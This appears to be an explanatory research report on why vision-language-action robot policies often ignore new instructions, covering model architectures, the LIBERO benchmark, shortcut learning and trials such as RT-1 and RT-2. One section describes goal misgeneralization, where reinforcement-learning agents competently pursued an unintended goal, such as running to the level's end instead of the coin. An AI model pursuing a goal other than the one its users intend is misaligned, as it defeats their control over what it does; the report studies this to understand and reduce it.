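# Do Robot Models Follow New Instructions? Generalization and Instruction Neglect in Vision-Language-Action Policies

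## How robots are instructed, and what it would mean for the instruction to act as a goal

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction such as "put the soup in the basket". It outputs small movements of the robot's arm and the opening or closing of the gripper at the end of it. In robotics, a policy is any trained network that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. A VLA is a policy that also takes an instruction, and its builders usually start from a vision-language model (VLM), a network trained on images and text from the web.

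The term "vision-language-action model" dates to July 2023, when *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) presented a Google DeepMind model, also called RT-2. Until then, Google had used a large model to write English commands and a small one on the robot to turn them into motion. According to *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), the team dropped the small model and trained the large one to control the robot directly. They hoped the model would use knowledge from the web when controlling the robot, and to some extent it did. When told to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, the robot moved it toward her photograph, although she did not appear in the robot data.

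When given a new instruction at a familiar table, the same kind of model often carries out the task it practised there instead. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports this in several leading VLAs. In this report, instruction neglect means acting much the same whatever the instruction. To understand how one kind of model can show both behaviours, it helps to know how it receives the instruction and what it would take for the instruction to work as a goal.

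### From images and words to movement

VLMs process their input together as one long sequence of tokens. Software splits the instruction into pieces of words and the image into small square patches, then turns each piece and patch into a list of numbers. In OpenVLA, an open-source model from Kim, Pertsch and colleagues (2024), a vision encoder processes the patches, and a small network called a projector converts the result into the format the language model expects. The language model (Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters) then takes in the patches and words together and produces an action. The robot carries out the action, the camera takes a new picture, and the model runs again with the same instruction. According to Lee, RT-2 might need dozens of these rounds to move one can.

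The standard notation for all this is

π(a | o, l)

which stands for the probability that the policy π assigns to an action a, given an observation o and an instruction l. The observation consists of the camera images and, in many models, the positions of the robot's joints. While the robot works, o changes constantly and l stays put. Whatever the words contribute has to enter through l, and the route from there to the movement is the instruction channel. If π(a | o, l) comes out the same for every l, the channel is dead, however well the robot performs.

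Many newer policies predict a chunk of actions at once. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts 50 actions at a time. Depending on the robot, it executes 16 of them (0.8 seconds of movement) or 25 (0.5 seconds) before it uses new visual information.

Models produce these numbers in two main ways. RT-2 generates them as text, the same way it generates words. It divides each dimension of movement into 256 bins, so that an action becomes eight whole numbers, for example "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". One number encodes whether to stop, three the displacement of the gripper, three its rotation and one how far it opens. OpenVLA uses the same method, but its bins span the range between the 1st and 99th percentile of the training actions, so that a few extreme movements don't widen the bins. Its language model reserves only 100 tokens for new uses, too few for 256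 bins, so Kim and colleagues overwrote the 256 tokens it used least.

The other way produces continuous numbers. Physical Intelligence's *π0* (2024), an announcement from the company that built the model, gives speed as the reason: dexterous work takes up to 50 motor commands a second, and VLMs emit only discrete tokens. So its engineers attached an action expert to a 3-billion-parameter VLM. This is a smaller set of weights, about 300 million, that generates movements while reading the internal states of the vision-language part. It does so by flow matching, a relative of the diffusion methods behind image generators. The program starts from a chunk of pure random noise. Given the noise, the images and the instruction, the network predicts a velocity v, meaning the direction in which the numbers have to change to become a sensible movement. The program then takes a small step that way and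 repeats:

A(τ + δ) = A(τ) + δ · v(A(τ), o, l)

Here A is the chunk, τ runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished movement), and δ is the step size. π0 takes ten steps of 0.1. Training mixes a demonstrated chunk x₁ with noise x₀ in a random proportion and penalises the gap between the predicted velocity v and x₁ − x₀ (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*). The starting noise does not depend on the instruction, so the words can alter the movement only through v (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Seeing Is Not Reaching*).

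Two variants turn up often in the experiments. OpenVLA-OFT is a reworked OpenVLA in which, according to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a small four-layer network replaces the output layer and emits continuous actions directly. π0.5, the successor to π0, can put a step of text before the movement. Told to put away the dishes, it first writes a subtask such as "pick up the plate" and then acts on the subtask. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, write this as a product, with l′ for the subtask:

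π(a, l′ | o, l) = π(a | o, l′) · π(l′ | o, l)

The movement depends only on l′, the subtask the model writes, so the robot can fail to follow the original request in two ways. The model can write the wrong subtask, or it can write the right one and then move as if it had written another.

### Where the skills come from

A VLA goes through several rounds of training, and papers use "pretraining" for two of them. First, the builders of the underlying VLM pretrain it on web images and text. Roboticists then train it on demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing a task while a person steers it by remote control. Papers also call this stage pretraining when the collection of demonstrations is large and varied. Finally, the roboticists may fine-tune the model by training it further on a small set of demonstrations from the tasks and the robot they care about.

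For RT-2, human operators ran 13 robots in kitchens for 17 months and recorded more than 130,000 demonstrations. Each has a short label made of a verb and one or more nouns ("pick", "7up can"). Brohan and colleagues kept web data in the training mix so that the model would retain its general concepts. OpenVLA trained on 970,000 demonstrations pooled from many laboratories and went through them 27 times, whereas language models usually make one or two passes. Its performance on real robots kept rising until it predicted more than 95% of the action tokens correctly. That many passes give a network many chances to memorize particular demonstrations. π0 trained on over 10,000 hours of robot data, and fine-tuning it for one further task took anywhere from 5 to more than 100 hours of demonstrations.

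The policies are all trained by imitation learning, with broadly the same objective: maximize the average of log π(a | o, l) over the demonstrations. This objective rewards matching the recorded movement regardless of how the network does it, so a policy can learn to ignore its instruction without being penalized in training.

### LIBERO

Most of the controlled experiments use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles objects in kitchens and on tabletops. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built it to study robots that learn one task after another, and VLA researchers later adopted it. It has 130 tasks, each with 50 demonstrations by human operators. VLA papers mostly report results on four suites of ten tasks each.

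In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, but there are two identical bowls, and only their location distinguishes the right one. In LIBERO-Object, each task involves picking up and putting down a different object. LIBERO-Long consists of longer tasks from a larger suite of 100. LIBERO-Goal's ten tasks share one scene, with the same objects in the same arrangement, and differ only in what the robot should do there, so a policy that relied only on the scene's appearance could not determine which task to do. In the other LIBERO suites, the scene often reveals the task.

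The simulator checks whether the final state of the world satisfies a formula, for instance that the top drawer is open and the bowl is inside it, but not whether the instruction played any part. Liu and colleagues also compared policies given a meaningful encoding of the task description with policies given an encoding of a bare task ID, and the descriptions did no better. Those policies were small networks from before the VLA era that learned tasks in sequence, so the result doesn't apply directly to VLAs. It does suggest that LIBERO requires little from language, because the instruction only has to identify one of the practised tasks, and a number can do that.

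### What a separable goal is

A system has a separable goal if someone can change its goal input alone and the system will use the same perception and skills to pursue the new goal. A satnav has one, because when a driver enters a new address, it uses the same map and route-finding method to plan a route there. A bus driver's memorized route also has a destination, but that destination is part of the route and can't be changed by itself.

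The idea has a history in writing on AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to pursue what people intend. This writing commonly divides an agent into a model of the world, a goal, and a planner that uses the model to reach the goal. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) uses a similar division in its proposal, "Just Retarget the Search". The proposal assumes that a trained system has an internal concept of what its users want, and that it also contains a general-purpose search process that can work towards many different targets. Researchers with good enough tools for reading networks could then find both and make the concept the target of the search. Wentworth said explicitly that either assumption could fail.

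Readers' strongest objections concerned the search process. One commenter on Wentworth's post argued that searching is slow compared with rules of thumb, and that training selects heavily for efficiency, so much of a system's competence may come from shortcuts specific to its usual goal. Another gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, which does search but gets its speed from heuristics about which moves win games. Those heuristics and its endgame tables would be useless if the goal were to keep as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replied that many heuristics depend on the environment and not on the goal (straight-line distance helps in a maze wherever the exit is), and that people are often given arbitrary tasks and work out how to do them.

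The chess example applies fairly well to robot arms. A policy might have one general ability to reach for whatever the instruction names, or it might have a set of well-learned movements, one for each task it practised, with no part that a new instruction could redirect.

The other source is the research on goal misgeneralization, where a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used rewards to train an agent in CoinRun, a video game in which it must dodge obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. Similarly, an agent trained in a maze with cheese always in the top right corner still went to that corner when the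 cheese was moved. In training, going right or to the corner had always led to the intended goal. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the problem.

Langosco and colleagues precisely defined "pursuing the wrong goal" by comparing two explanations of an agent's behaviour, that some reward function drives it or that it comes from a fixed program with no aim. They count a case as goal misgeneralization if the agent earns little of the intended reward but the goal-driven explanation still fits better on average. This test is laborious, and they could compute it only in a small grid world.

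VLAs allow a simpler test. The CoinRun agent's goal was trained into it, and it had no input for specifying a different one. A VLA is given its goal with each run, so a researcher can keep the scene the same, change the instruction and see where the gripper goes. This test doesn't assume that the network searches or plans. A policy that only locates the named object and reaches for it would pass when the nouns change, and that would already be a modest kind of separable goal, but the policy might still fail when the verbs change.

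### Soup and butter

There are three simple hypotheses about what the instruction does in a given policy. If it works as a separable goal, the policy finds the named object in the current image and goes there. If the policy relies on an instruction shortcut, it uses the words to retrieve where the named object was during training and moves the arm there. If it relies on a scene shortcut, it picks the task from how the scene looks, and the words make little difference. Zhang and colleagues name both shortcuts in a study of six VLAs. The three hypotheses differ in how the policy chooses the destination. Under either shortcut, it still uses the cameras to help steer the arm there.

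A hypothetical policy has been trained on demonstrations at two tables. On the soup table, the soup is at the front left and a pack of butter is at the back right, and in every demonstration the soup goes into the basket. On the butter table, the butter is at the front right, and in every demonstration it goes into the basket. All the tests below use the soup table.

| Change | Separable goal | Instruction shortcut | Scene shortcut |
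|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction swapped: "put the butter in the basket" | Goes to the back right, where the butter is | Goes to the front right, where the butter lay in training | Goes to the front left and takes the soup |
| Instruction removed | Has no goal; may fall back on habit | Recalls no place; hard to predict | Puts the soup in the basket |
| Instruction reworded: "drop the tinned soup into the basket" | Takes the soup, if the model understands the phrase | Takes the soup if the phrase is close enough to the trained one | Takes the soup |
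| Objects moved: soup and butter trade places, "put the soup in the basket" | Goes to the back right, where the soup is now | Goes to the front left and finds butter | Goes to the front left and finds butter, if the scene still looks familiar |
| New verb: "push the soup to the edge" | Tries to push the soup | Picks the soup up as usual | Puts the soup in the basket |

The swap is the most informative row because the arm would go to a different place under each of the three hypotheses. "Put the butter in the basket" is a counterfactual instruction here, meaning a feasible request for a familiar scene that differs from the task trained in that scene. The swap separates all three hypotheses only because the butter is not in its training place. If it had been at the front right on both tables, a policy that remembers where the butter was and a policy that looks for it would have done the same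 thing. LIBERO-Goal has this weakness. Its objects are always in their training places, so a policy with a pure instruction shortcut could score perfectly, and the suite catches only scene shortcuts.

Moving the object has the opposite limitation. It distinguishes a policy that uses visual input from one that doesn't, but it can't distinguish the two shortcuts from each other because both lead to the front left. Zhang and colleagues note this limitation in their own relocation test, so they combine it with a swap.

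A policy that succeeds on every paraphrase of an instruction may understand language well or may ignore it, and the success rate is the same in both cases. Wulff and Cangelosi use a graded series of changes to the text that helps distinguish the two: synonyms, more general words, reversed directions, objects that are not in the scene, and no text at all. A policy that follows its instruction should act the same when a word is replaced by a synonym but change its behavior when the direction is reversed.

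With an empty instruction, the policy receives no text. If the robot still puts the soup in the basket, the scene was enough to select the task, but the policy might still have followed a request for butter. A sensible person given no instructions might also guess from the scene that the soup goes in the basket.

When an instruction uses a new verb, the policy may fail because it lacks the skill. If it has pushed other things before, a failure to push the soup is evidence about how it uses the instruction. Otherwise, we can learn very little from a failed attempt, and only smooth performance of the old task would point to a shortcut.

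A real policy may not fit just one column. Zhang and colleagues observe that a policy can depend on both the scene and the instruction, and that different cues can produce similar failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 runs of the swap test end with 50 grasps at the soup, 30 at the butter's position in training and 20 at the butter. Calling this policy either a memorizer or an instruction follower would discard most of the result. The mixture can also differ between scenes, or between nouns and verbs in one sentence. Useful experiments therefore record where the gripper went in each run.

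### Clumsiness and the wrong task

Suppose a robot is asked to put the butter in the basket. It scores zero on task success whether it reaches for the butter and drops it or neatly puts the soup in the basket instead, but the two failures are very different. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes the underlying distinction by setting two requirements for a trained policy: it must act capably in new situations, and it must use its capabilities for the intended goal.

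The remedies also differ. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with one internal model of how the world works and another of which outcomes are worth having. Improving the first model makes the system less clumsy, but if the second is wrong, that improvement can make things worse because the system pursues the wrong goal more competently. For example, if a robot has learned to put the soup in the basket whenever it sees a certain scene, better grasping makes it do so more reliably, even when the instruction asks for something else.

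To separate the two kinds of failure, Fang and colleagues report a grounding rate alongside task success. This is the share of trials in which the gripper touches the object named in the instruction, whether or not it finishes the job. They also measure how often the robot instead completes the task it was originally trained to do in that scene. A high grounding rate with low success suggests that the robot was clumsy. If it completes the old task, it was able to act but did the wrong thing. The grounding rate can overcount, though, because a gripper told to pick up the butter may brush against it on its way to the soup. Langosco and colleagues accounted for similar accidental contact by working out how often an agent would hit a coin if the coin were invisible.

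The instruction shortcut is the hardest to classify by eye. When a policy with this shortcut is given the soup table and asked for butter, it reaches to the front right and closes its gripper on nothing. On video this looks like a bad grasp, and only someone who knows where the butter was during training can tell that the arm went where it had learned to go.

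## Why training on demonstrations can leave the instruction unused

A policy can match its demonstrations almost perfectly and still respond to the wrong thing. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The camera's view includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. This fails when the network drives, because the light comes on only once the car is already braking. The same network drives well if its trainers cover the dashboard.

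De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, where the policy mistakes something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause. They produced it deliberately in several control tasks and video games by showing the policy its previous action. In Pong, the policy with this extra information predicted unseen demonstrations better but played worse. They also cite driving experiments by Wang and colleagues, where a network that saw the car's recent path had a better validation score than one that didn't, but about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). We therefore can't tell what a policy is responding to from how well it predicts unseen demonstrations.

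In a robot demonstration, the operator picks up the soup rather than the butter because of the instruction, while the look of the scene often just accompanies that choice. *CofactVLA* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes instruction neglect as a case of causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies an action instead of its cause. The analogy is imperfect because the operator also has to look at the scene to find the soup. Researchers also disagree about what explains older cases of causal confusion. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) attributes them to covariate shift with finite data, where the policy's own actions take it into situations that the recordings barely cover. More demonstrations might be enough if covariate shift also fully explained instruction neglect, but some kinds of demonstration never require a policy to use its instruction,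 however many of them there are.

### How much the instruction adds

Bayes' rule, with the observation o held fixed, splits the behaviour in the demonstrations into two factors:

P(a | o, l) = P(a | o) · P(l | a, o) / P(l | o)

The denominator is the same for every action, so

P(a | o, l) ∝ P(a | o) · P(l | a, o)

The first factor, P(a | o), is how often operators made movement a when the scene looked like o, and it acts as a habit. The second is the probability that the label was l when an operator made movement a in scene o. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, built a policy called BayesVLA with a separate component for each factor. An ordinary VLA computes the left-hand side directly, but the equation still describes its training data.

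If every demonstration in a scene has the same label, the second factor equals 1 for every movement that occurs there. Then P(a | o, l) = P(a | o), so the instruction does not change the distribution over movements.

Information theory extends this to less extreme cases. The entropy H(l | o) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the scene is known. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The mutual information I(a; l | o) is the amount by which learning the instruction reduces uncertainty about the action. It works equally in both directions:

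I(a; l | o) = H(a | o) − H(a | o, l) = H(l | o) − H(l | a, o)

Entropy over a set of instructions can't be negative, so the last expression gives the bound

I(a; l | o) ≤ H(l | o)

In words, the instruction can't add more information about the action than the scene has left open about the instruction.

The lowest average loss a policy can reach is H(a | o, l) if it uses the instruction and H(a | o) if it doesn't. The difference is I(a; l | o). Xu and colleagues conclude that if H(l | o) is at most ε, ignoring language raises that minimum by at most ε. They expect ε to be small in most robot datasets because the scene often suggests the task. For example, a visible drawer usually means the task is to open or close it.

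The derivation assumes a loss based on log-probabilities, whereas π0 and similar models minimize a squared error. The conclusion also holds for these models when each scene has only one task. The scene then determines the instruction, so the best prediction from the images alone is the same as the best prediction from the images and the instruction.

### Three worked examples

**One task per scene.** At the soup table from the previous section, every demonstration puts the soup in the basket, so H(l | o) is zero. A policy that ignores language can therefore reach the lowest possible loss. More demonstrations of the same task at the same table would not change this.

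When one scene has ten equally common tasks, as is roughly the case in LIBERO-Goal, H(l | o) is log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, and a policy without language has to guess which task is requested. If it can carry out the tasks competently and the testers request each one equally often, it should succeed about one time in ten, whether it picks at random or always does the same task.

Even here, the instruction is informative only for part of each demonstration. Once the gripper is carrying a bowl towards the stove, the image is enough to identify the task, and H(l | o) falls towards zero. Training averages the loss over all frames. If, for illustration, the task is unclear from the image only during the first fifth of each demonstration, the instruction provides at most 0.2 × 3.3 ≈ 0.7 bits per frame on average. Yet the robot's actions in those early frames determine whether it does the right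 task.

**One task in 95% of a scene's demonstrations.** Call the common task A and the rare one B. When someone requests B, the odds are

P(B | o, l) / P(A | o, l) = (0.05 / 0.95) × P(l | B, o) / P(l | A, o)

The first fraction is 1/19, so the instruction has to favour B by more than 19 to 1 before B becomes the likelier action. Correctly labelled data meets this condition, because operators who did A never had the label for B, which makes the last ratio infinite. A perfect learner would therefore follow the instruction every time. A real network only estimates the ratio, and its estimate may be much weaker for an unfamiliar phrasing. If the words favour B by only 5 to 1, the policy does B about 21% of the time. Training also provides little pressure to improve the estimate, because H(l | o) is only 0.29 bits and a policy that always did A would be right in 95% of the demonstrations.

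An instruction can be even harder to follow when it is counterfactual, meaning that it asks for a task that is feasible in a scene but that operators didn't demonstrate there. Fang and colleagues distinguish these tasks from the demonstrated ones. The scene's demonstrations put the habit term, the probability of an action given the scene alone, at zero for the undemonstrated tasks, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what a network will do.

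### When the instruction is enough by itself

The bound concerns the scene shortcut, but a similar argument applies to the instruction shortcut, with the roles of words and images reversed. Let p be the place where the named object sits. If each object always sits in the same place, the instruction determines p, so H(p | l) = 0. A policy can then choose its destination from memory, without looking for the object, and still fit the data perfectly.

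LIBERO-Goal therefore detects only scene shortcuts. Its scene leaves 3.3 bits of uncertainty about the task, but H(p | l) is zero. Adding more tasks to a scene removes the scene shortcut but leaves the instruction shortcut intact.

Zhang and colleagues found direct evidence that the two ways of choosing a destination are hard to tell apart in familiar scenes. They blocked the part of π0.5 that generates actions from reading the instruction directly, so the instruction could influence it only through the model's processing of the image. When the objects were where they had been in training, the robot still reached the right one in 199 of 200 runs.

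To rule out both shortcuts, the demonstrations would have to include several requested tasks in the same scene and vary the objects' starting positions independently of the request.

### Models trained without any instructions

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a policy performs using only the scene. They trained a VLA built on Qwen3-VL, a 4-billion-parameter VLM, on three datasets with the instructions removed. They then introduced a training method that rewards actions that carry information about the instruction.

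The first used RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, with 24 tabletop tasks for a humanoid robot. The model without language succeeded in 44.6% of trials, compared with 47.8% for the same architecture with language. At 50 trials per task, a difference this small could well be due to chance. Some individual tasks changed much more. Without instructions, the success rate for moving an object from a plate to a bowl fell from 60% to 26%, while the rate for putting a bottle in a cabinet rose from 46% to 70%. Both models failed in more than half of trials, so many of the failures were probably unrelated to language.

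The second pilot trained one model on all four LIBERO suites:

| Suite | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The Goal result is almost exactly the one in ten that the second worked example predicts. The model lost at most eight points in the other three suites, where Lian and colleagues say each scene corresponds to a single task.

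For the third pilot, Lian and colleagues used real-robot demonstrations from BridgeData V2 and the kitchen data that Google collected for RT-1, the predecessor of RT-2. The model without language reached an action loss of 0.13, against 0.08 with language. They call these losses comparable, which seems too generous because the loss without language is about 60% higher. They then ran the policies in SimplerEnv, a simulator with versions of these robots' tasks, where the model without language almost never succeeded. They treat this result as their key evidence for a vision shortcut that fails in unfamiliar surroundings. However, the model with language averaged 55.2% success on the same simulated tasks, so it must have gained something important from the instructions.

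These pilots show that a policy can do well on RoboCasa and most of LIBERO without language, but not that a policy trained with language ignores it. The ordinary model scored 97.4% on LIBERO-Goal, which would be impossible if it ignored language.

Lian and colleagues tried to measure H(l | o) in trained models by testing how well they could predict the LIBERO-Goal instruction from the image. The ordinary model's error was 8.51 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the error of the model trained with their method was 9.47. They interpreted the ordinary model's lower error as overconfidence about the task. But assigning equal probability to each of the ten possible instructions would give an error of only about 2.3 nats for the entire sentence. Both models did far worse than that, so the comparison probably reflects how poorly they generate text more than what they infer from the scene.

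### Why training would settle on a shortcut

If several policies fit the demonstrations equally well, the loss alone doesn't determine which one training produces. Xu and colleagues argue that training produces a vision-only policy because it is simpler. Their inequality doesn't establish that training favors the simpler policy, because it only shows that ignoring the instruction adds little to the loss. Experiments that vary the training data provide better evidence.

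In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied Open X-Embodiment, a pool of over a million robot demonstrations from many laboratories. Each laboratory has its own tables, cameras and tasks, so the pool consists of visually separate subsets. They asked three policies trained on the pool to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one subset. All three instead picked up a Coke can, a task found only in another subset.

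Their theory treats the task-relevant factors u (such as the instruction and object positions) and the irrelevant factors v (such as the camera angle) as random variables. Suppose two equally large datasets share no values of either, and that u and v are independent within each. The camera angle then reveals which dataset a demonstration comes from, and this is 1 bit of information about the task. Relative to the total variety, the correlation is

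2 · I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum of the four entropies within the two datasets. With one angle and one task in each, C is 0 and the correlation is complete. With four equally common values of each factor in each dataset, C is 8 and the correlation falls to a third. The shared bit itself is still there, though, and extra variety only makes it a smaller part of the whole. To reduce the bit, the datasets have to overlap.

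Xing and colleagues tested this in LIBERO with two training datasets, each pairing a different range of camera angles with a different set of object positions, and swapped the pairings at test time. More variety within each dataset and smaller gaps between the camera ranges both reduced reliance on the shortcut in all the models they tried, including π0. But added variety hurt when it introduced a new correlation. When they raised the number of camera angles from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own angle, a small VLA's success on the swapped pairings fell to zero.

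They also fine-tuned π0 on a real arm, using demonstrations of one instruction filmed only from camera position A and demonstrations of another filmed only from B. When they gave the second instruction from position A, the robot often did the first task. Success on such mismatched pairs was 20%, and human raters scored the robot's reliance on the shortcut at 0.6, where 0 means none. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, raised success to 75% and lowered the score to 0. The camera position no longer determined the instruction, so H(l | o) was above zero. The extra demonstrations might have helped in other ways, but success also rose to 55% when the existing demonstrations were supplemented with synthetic views from the opposite camera position. This is fairly good evidence that the correlation between camera position and instruction caused the failures.

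Xing and colleagues suspect that networks favour visual shortcuts because the separate clusters of training data differ much more in appearance than in wording, and networks tend to learn large, simple differences first. They support this with an analysis of linear models, which is at most weak evidence about VLAs.

### Few sentences, many image tokens and forgotten language

Researchers offer three further explanations, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

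Robot datasets contain few distinct sentences. In *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026) counted 577 different instructions in the RT-1 data, built from 49 words, and 112 in LIBERO. In every VLA dataset they examined, fewer than 2% of the instructions were unique. These percentages are hard to compare because the RT-1 total of 3.7 million instructions far exceeds the number of demonstrations and seems to count each sentence many times. The researchers say their findings don't isolate linguistic diversity as a cause of poor performance.

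The information bound helps explain why the number of sentences may be the wrong thing to count. If half the demonstrations at the soup table were labelled "drop the tinned soup into the basket", H(l | o) would rise from 0 to 1 bit, but the instruction would still add nothing about the action. Paraphrases may help a policy understand new wording without making the instruction any more useful for predicting the action. Wanna and colleagues' finding that verbs and objects are strongly correlated is more relevant. In the RT-1 data, for example, operators often pick up the banana and never "move" it, so a policy that reads only the noun can still get the verb right.

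The second explanation is that the input contains far more image data than text. Fang and colleagues note that a VLA typically receives dozens of text tokens and hundreds or thousands of image tokens, and they suggest that this could reduce the instruction's influence. They present this as a risk and don't test it separately. *CofactVLA* similarly attributes the problem to the imbalance between dense images and sparse words.

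The imbalance between image and instruction tokens probably doesn't matter much by itself. *Mitigating Action-Relation Hallucinations in LVLMs via Relation-aware Visual Enhancement* (2026) found that image tokens made up 87.8% of the input to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a VLM that doesn't control robots, yet text tokens received roughly 10 to 100 times as much attention, the weight that a network gives to a token when it combines information. The balance can be different in VLAs. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports that instruction tokens contribute relatively little to action generation in π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. But *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) compared VLAs whose action heads, the parts that generate movements, were initialized either from a VLM or at random. The VLM-initialized heads put several times more attention on the instruction, and the token count can't explain that difference.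 Attention is also only a rough guide to influence. A simpler reason to doubt that the count matters much is that ordinary VLAs learn to use the instructions in LIBERO-Goal, which are just as short as those in the other suites.

The third explanation is that robot training damages the language ability inherited from the VLM. This happens in at least some models. When Lian and colleagues gave their ordinary VLA a math problem, it produced repetitive gibberish, whereas the original VLM solved the problem. They suggest that the shortcut contributes to the damage, because training does little to preserve language processing when instructions are redundant for control. If so, the damage is partly a result of instruction neglect, though it may then make the neglect worse.

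Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, tested a common protection against forgetting, which stops the action expert's training signal from altering the VLM. On a simulated pick-and-place benchmark, this barely changed success with unseen objects (58%, against 56% without protection) but lowered success with unseen containers from 66% to 40%. They then trained the action expert on images and movements alone before introducing instructions. With the VLM free to change, success rose to 84% with unseen objects and 92% with unseen containers. In this experiment, protecting the VLM was neither sufficient nor necessary for generalizing to unseen objects and containers.

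A period of training without instructions can improve instruction following, even though it teaches the model to predict actions from observations alone, P(a | o). Xu and colleagues (2025) plausibly argue that once the action expert has learned what it can from vision, the instruction is the main remaining way to reduce the loss. Their bound implies that this can work only if the scenes leave some uncertainty about the task. The soup table leaves none, so the model would have nothing left to learn from the instruction.

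## Robot trials with unseen objects, verbs and scenes

When the scene already reveals the task, imitation learning does little to make a policy use its instruction. But since at least 2022, robots have carried out requests that nobody had demonstrated. Most of the evidence comes from the companies and laboratories that built the policies. They tested the policies on physical robots with unfamiliar objects, requests and rooms, and published success rates under headings such as "unseen tasks". Those headings cover quite different kinds of novelty, some of which have little to do with the instruction.

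### What can be new in a request

Suppose a policy has practised putting soup in a basket and pushing butter to the edge of a table. A request can then be new in at least four ways:

| What is new | Example | What the policy needs |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | "put the toy octopus in the basket" | To recognize the octopus and make a practised movement |
| Phrasing | "drop the tinned soup into the basket" | To connect the words with a practised task |
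| Pairing | "push the soup to the edge" | To combine a practised verb with a practised object |
| Movement | "stir the soup" | To produce a movement that no demonstration contains |

When an instruction names a new object, such as a toy octopus, the policy can't use the instruction shortcut of recalling where the object was during training. It has to find the octopus in the image, unless it can succeed without knowing what the word means. A new pairing of a familiar verb and noun tests whether the policy uses the two words separately or treats the whole sentence as a label for one practised movement. Developers also give familiar requests in new kitchens or on patterned tablecloths, but this mostly tests vision.

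### RT-1 and new pairings

The first large trial of new pairings used RT-1, a policy that was not built on a VLM (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022). Its network of 35 million parameters learned from the 130,000 kitchen demonstrations that Google later reused for RT-2. A sentence encoder turns the instruction into a list of numbers, which adjusts the layers that process the image. The instruction can therefore affect which visual features the network extracts.

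The researchers kept some instructions out of training but made sure that every verb and object in them appeared in other instructions. Of the 53 held-out instructions they list, 30 have the form "move X near Y", for example "move coke can near water bottle". RT-1 succeeded on 76% of the new instructions and 97% of those it had been trained on.

Their main text, though, gives the number of new instructions as 21, and every score they report for new instructions matches a whole number out of 21. The 76% is 16 out of 21, so it probably comes from 21 trials, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 89%.

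This is still decent evidence that RT-1 used the words. The training scenes usually contained several objects, and the robot could pick up the same can, knock it over or move it next to an apple. A policy that treated each instruction as a label for one practised movement would have no movement for a held-out sentence. However, some of the new instructions were close to old ones. "Pick sponge" was new, but a robot that has moved a sponge next to other things has already practised picking it up.

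Brohan and colleagues also trained BC-Z, an older Google design, on the same demonstrations. It succeeded on 72% of practised instructions but only 19% of new ones, which fits the earlier point that demonstrations alone don't determine how a policy uses its instruction.

Another experiment in the same work tested how far RT-1 could recombine what it had learned. The researchers asked it to control a real robot and handle objects that appeared in none of the real demonstrations. It picked them up in 23% of trials and moved them next to something else in 7%. The researchers then added 518,000 simulated demonstrations in which a robot picked these objects up. Success at picking rose to 87%, but success at moving reached only 33%, even though RT-1 had practised moving many other things. Learning one action with an object in simulation evidently gave the policy only part of what it needed to perform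 another action with that object.

Brohan and colleagues also concluded that data diversity matters more than quantity, based on an average over new instructions, extra clutter and new backgrounds. For new instructions alone, removing a quarter of the tasks lowered success from 76% to 67%, while halving the data and keeping all the tasks lowered it to 52%. The removed tasks made up only 3% of the data, so diversity may still matter more per demonstration, but the gap between 76% and 67% is only two trials.

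### RT-2 and words from the web

RT-2 learned from the same robot demonstrations as RT-1 but started from a VLM trained on web data, so comparing the two gives a rough measure of what web training adds. The measure is rough because RT-2 is also hundreds of times larger. Brohan and colleagues ran about 6,000 trials in all. They tested two versions of RT-2, one with 55 billion parameters built on the VLM PaLI-X and one with 12 billion built on PaLM-E.

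| Success rate (%) | RT-1 | RT-2, 55 billion | RT-2, 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised tasks | 92 | 91 | 93 |
| New objects, easy / hard | 31 / 43 | 70 / 62 | 84 / 76 |
| New backgrounds, easy / hard | 71 / 9 | 96 / 48 | 75 / 71 |
| New surroundings, easy / hard | 26 / 14 | 63 / 35 | 36 / 33 |
| Symbols | 16 | 82 | 36 |
| Reasoning | 16 | 46 | 43 |
| Recognizing people | 20 | 53 | 43 |

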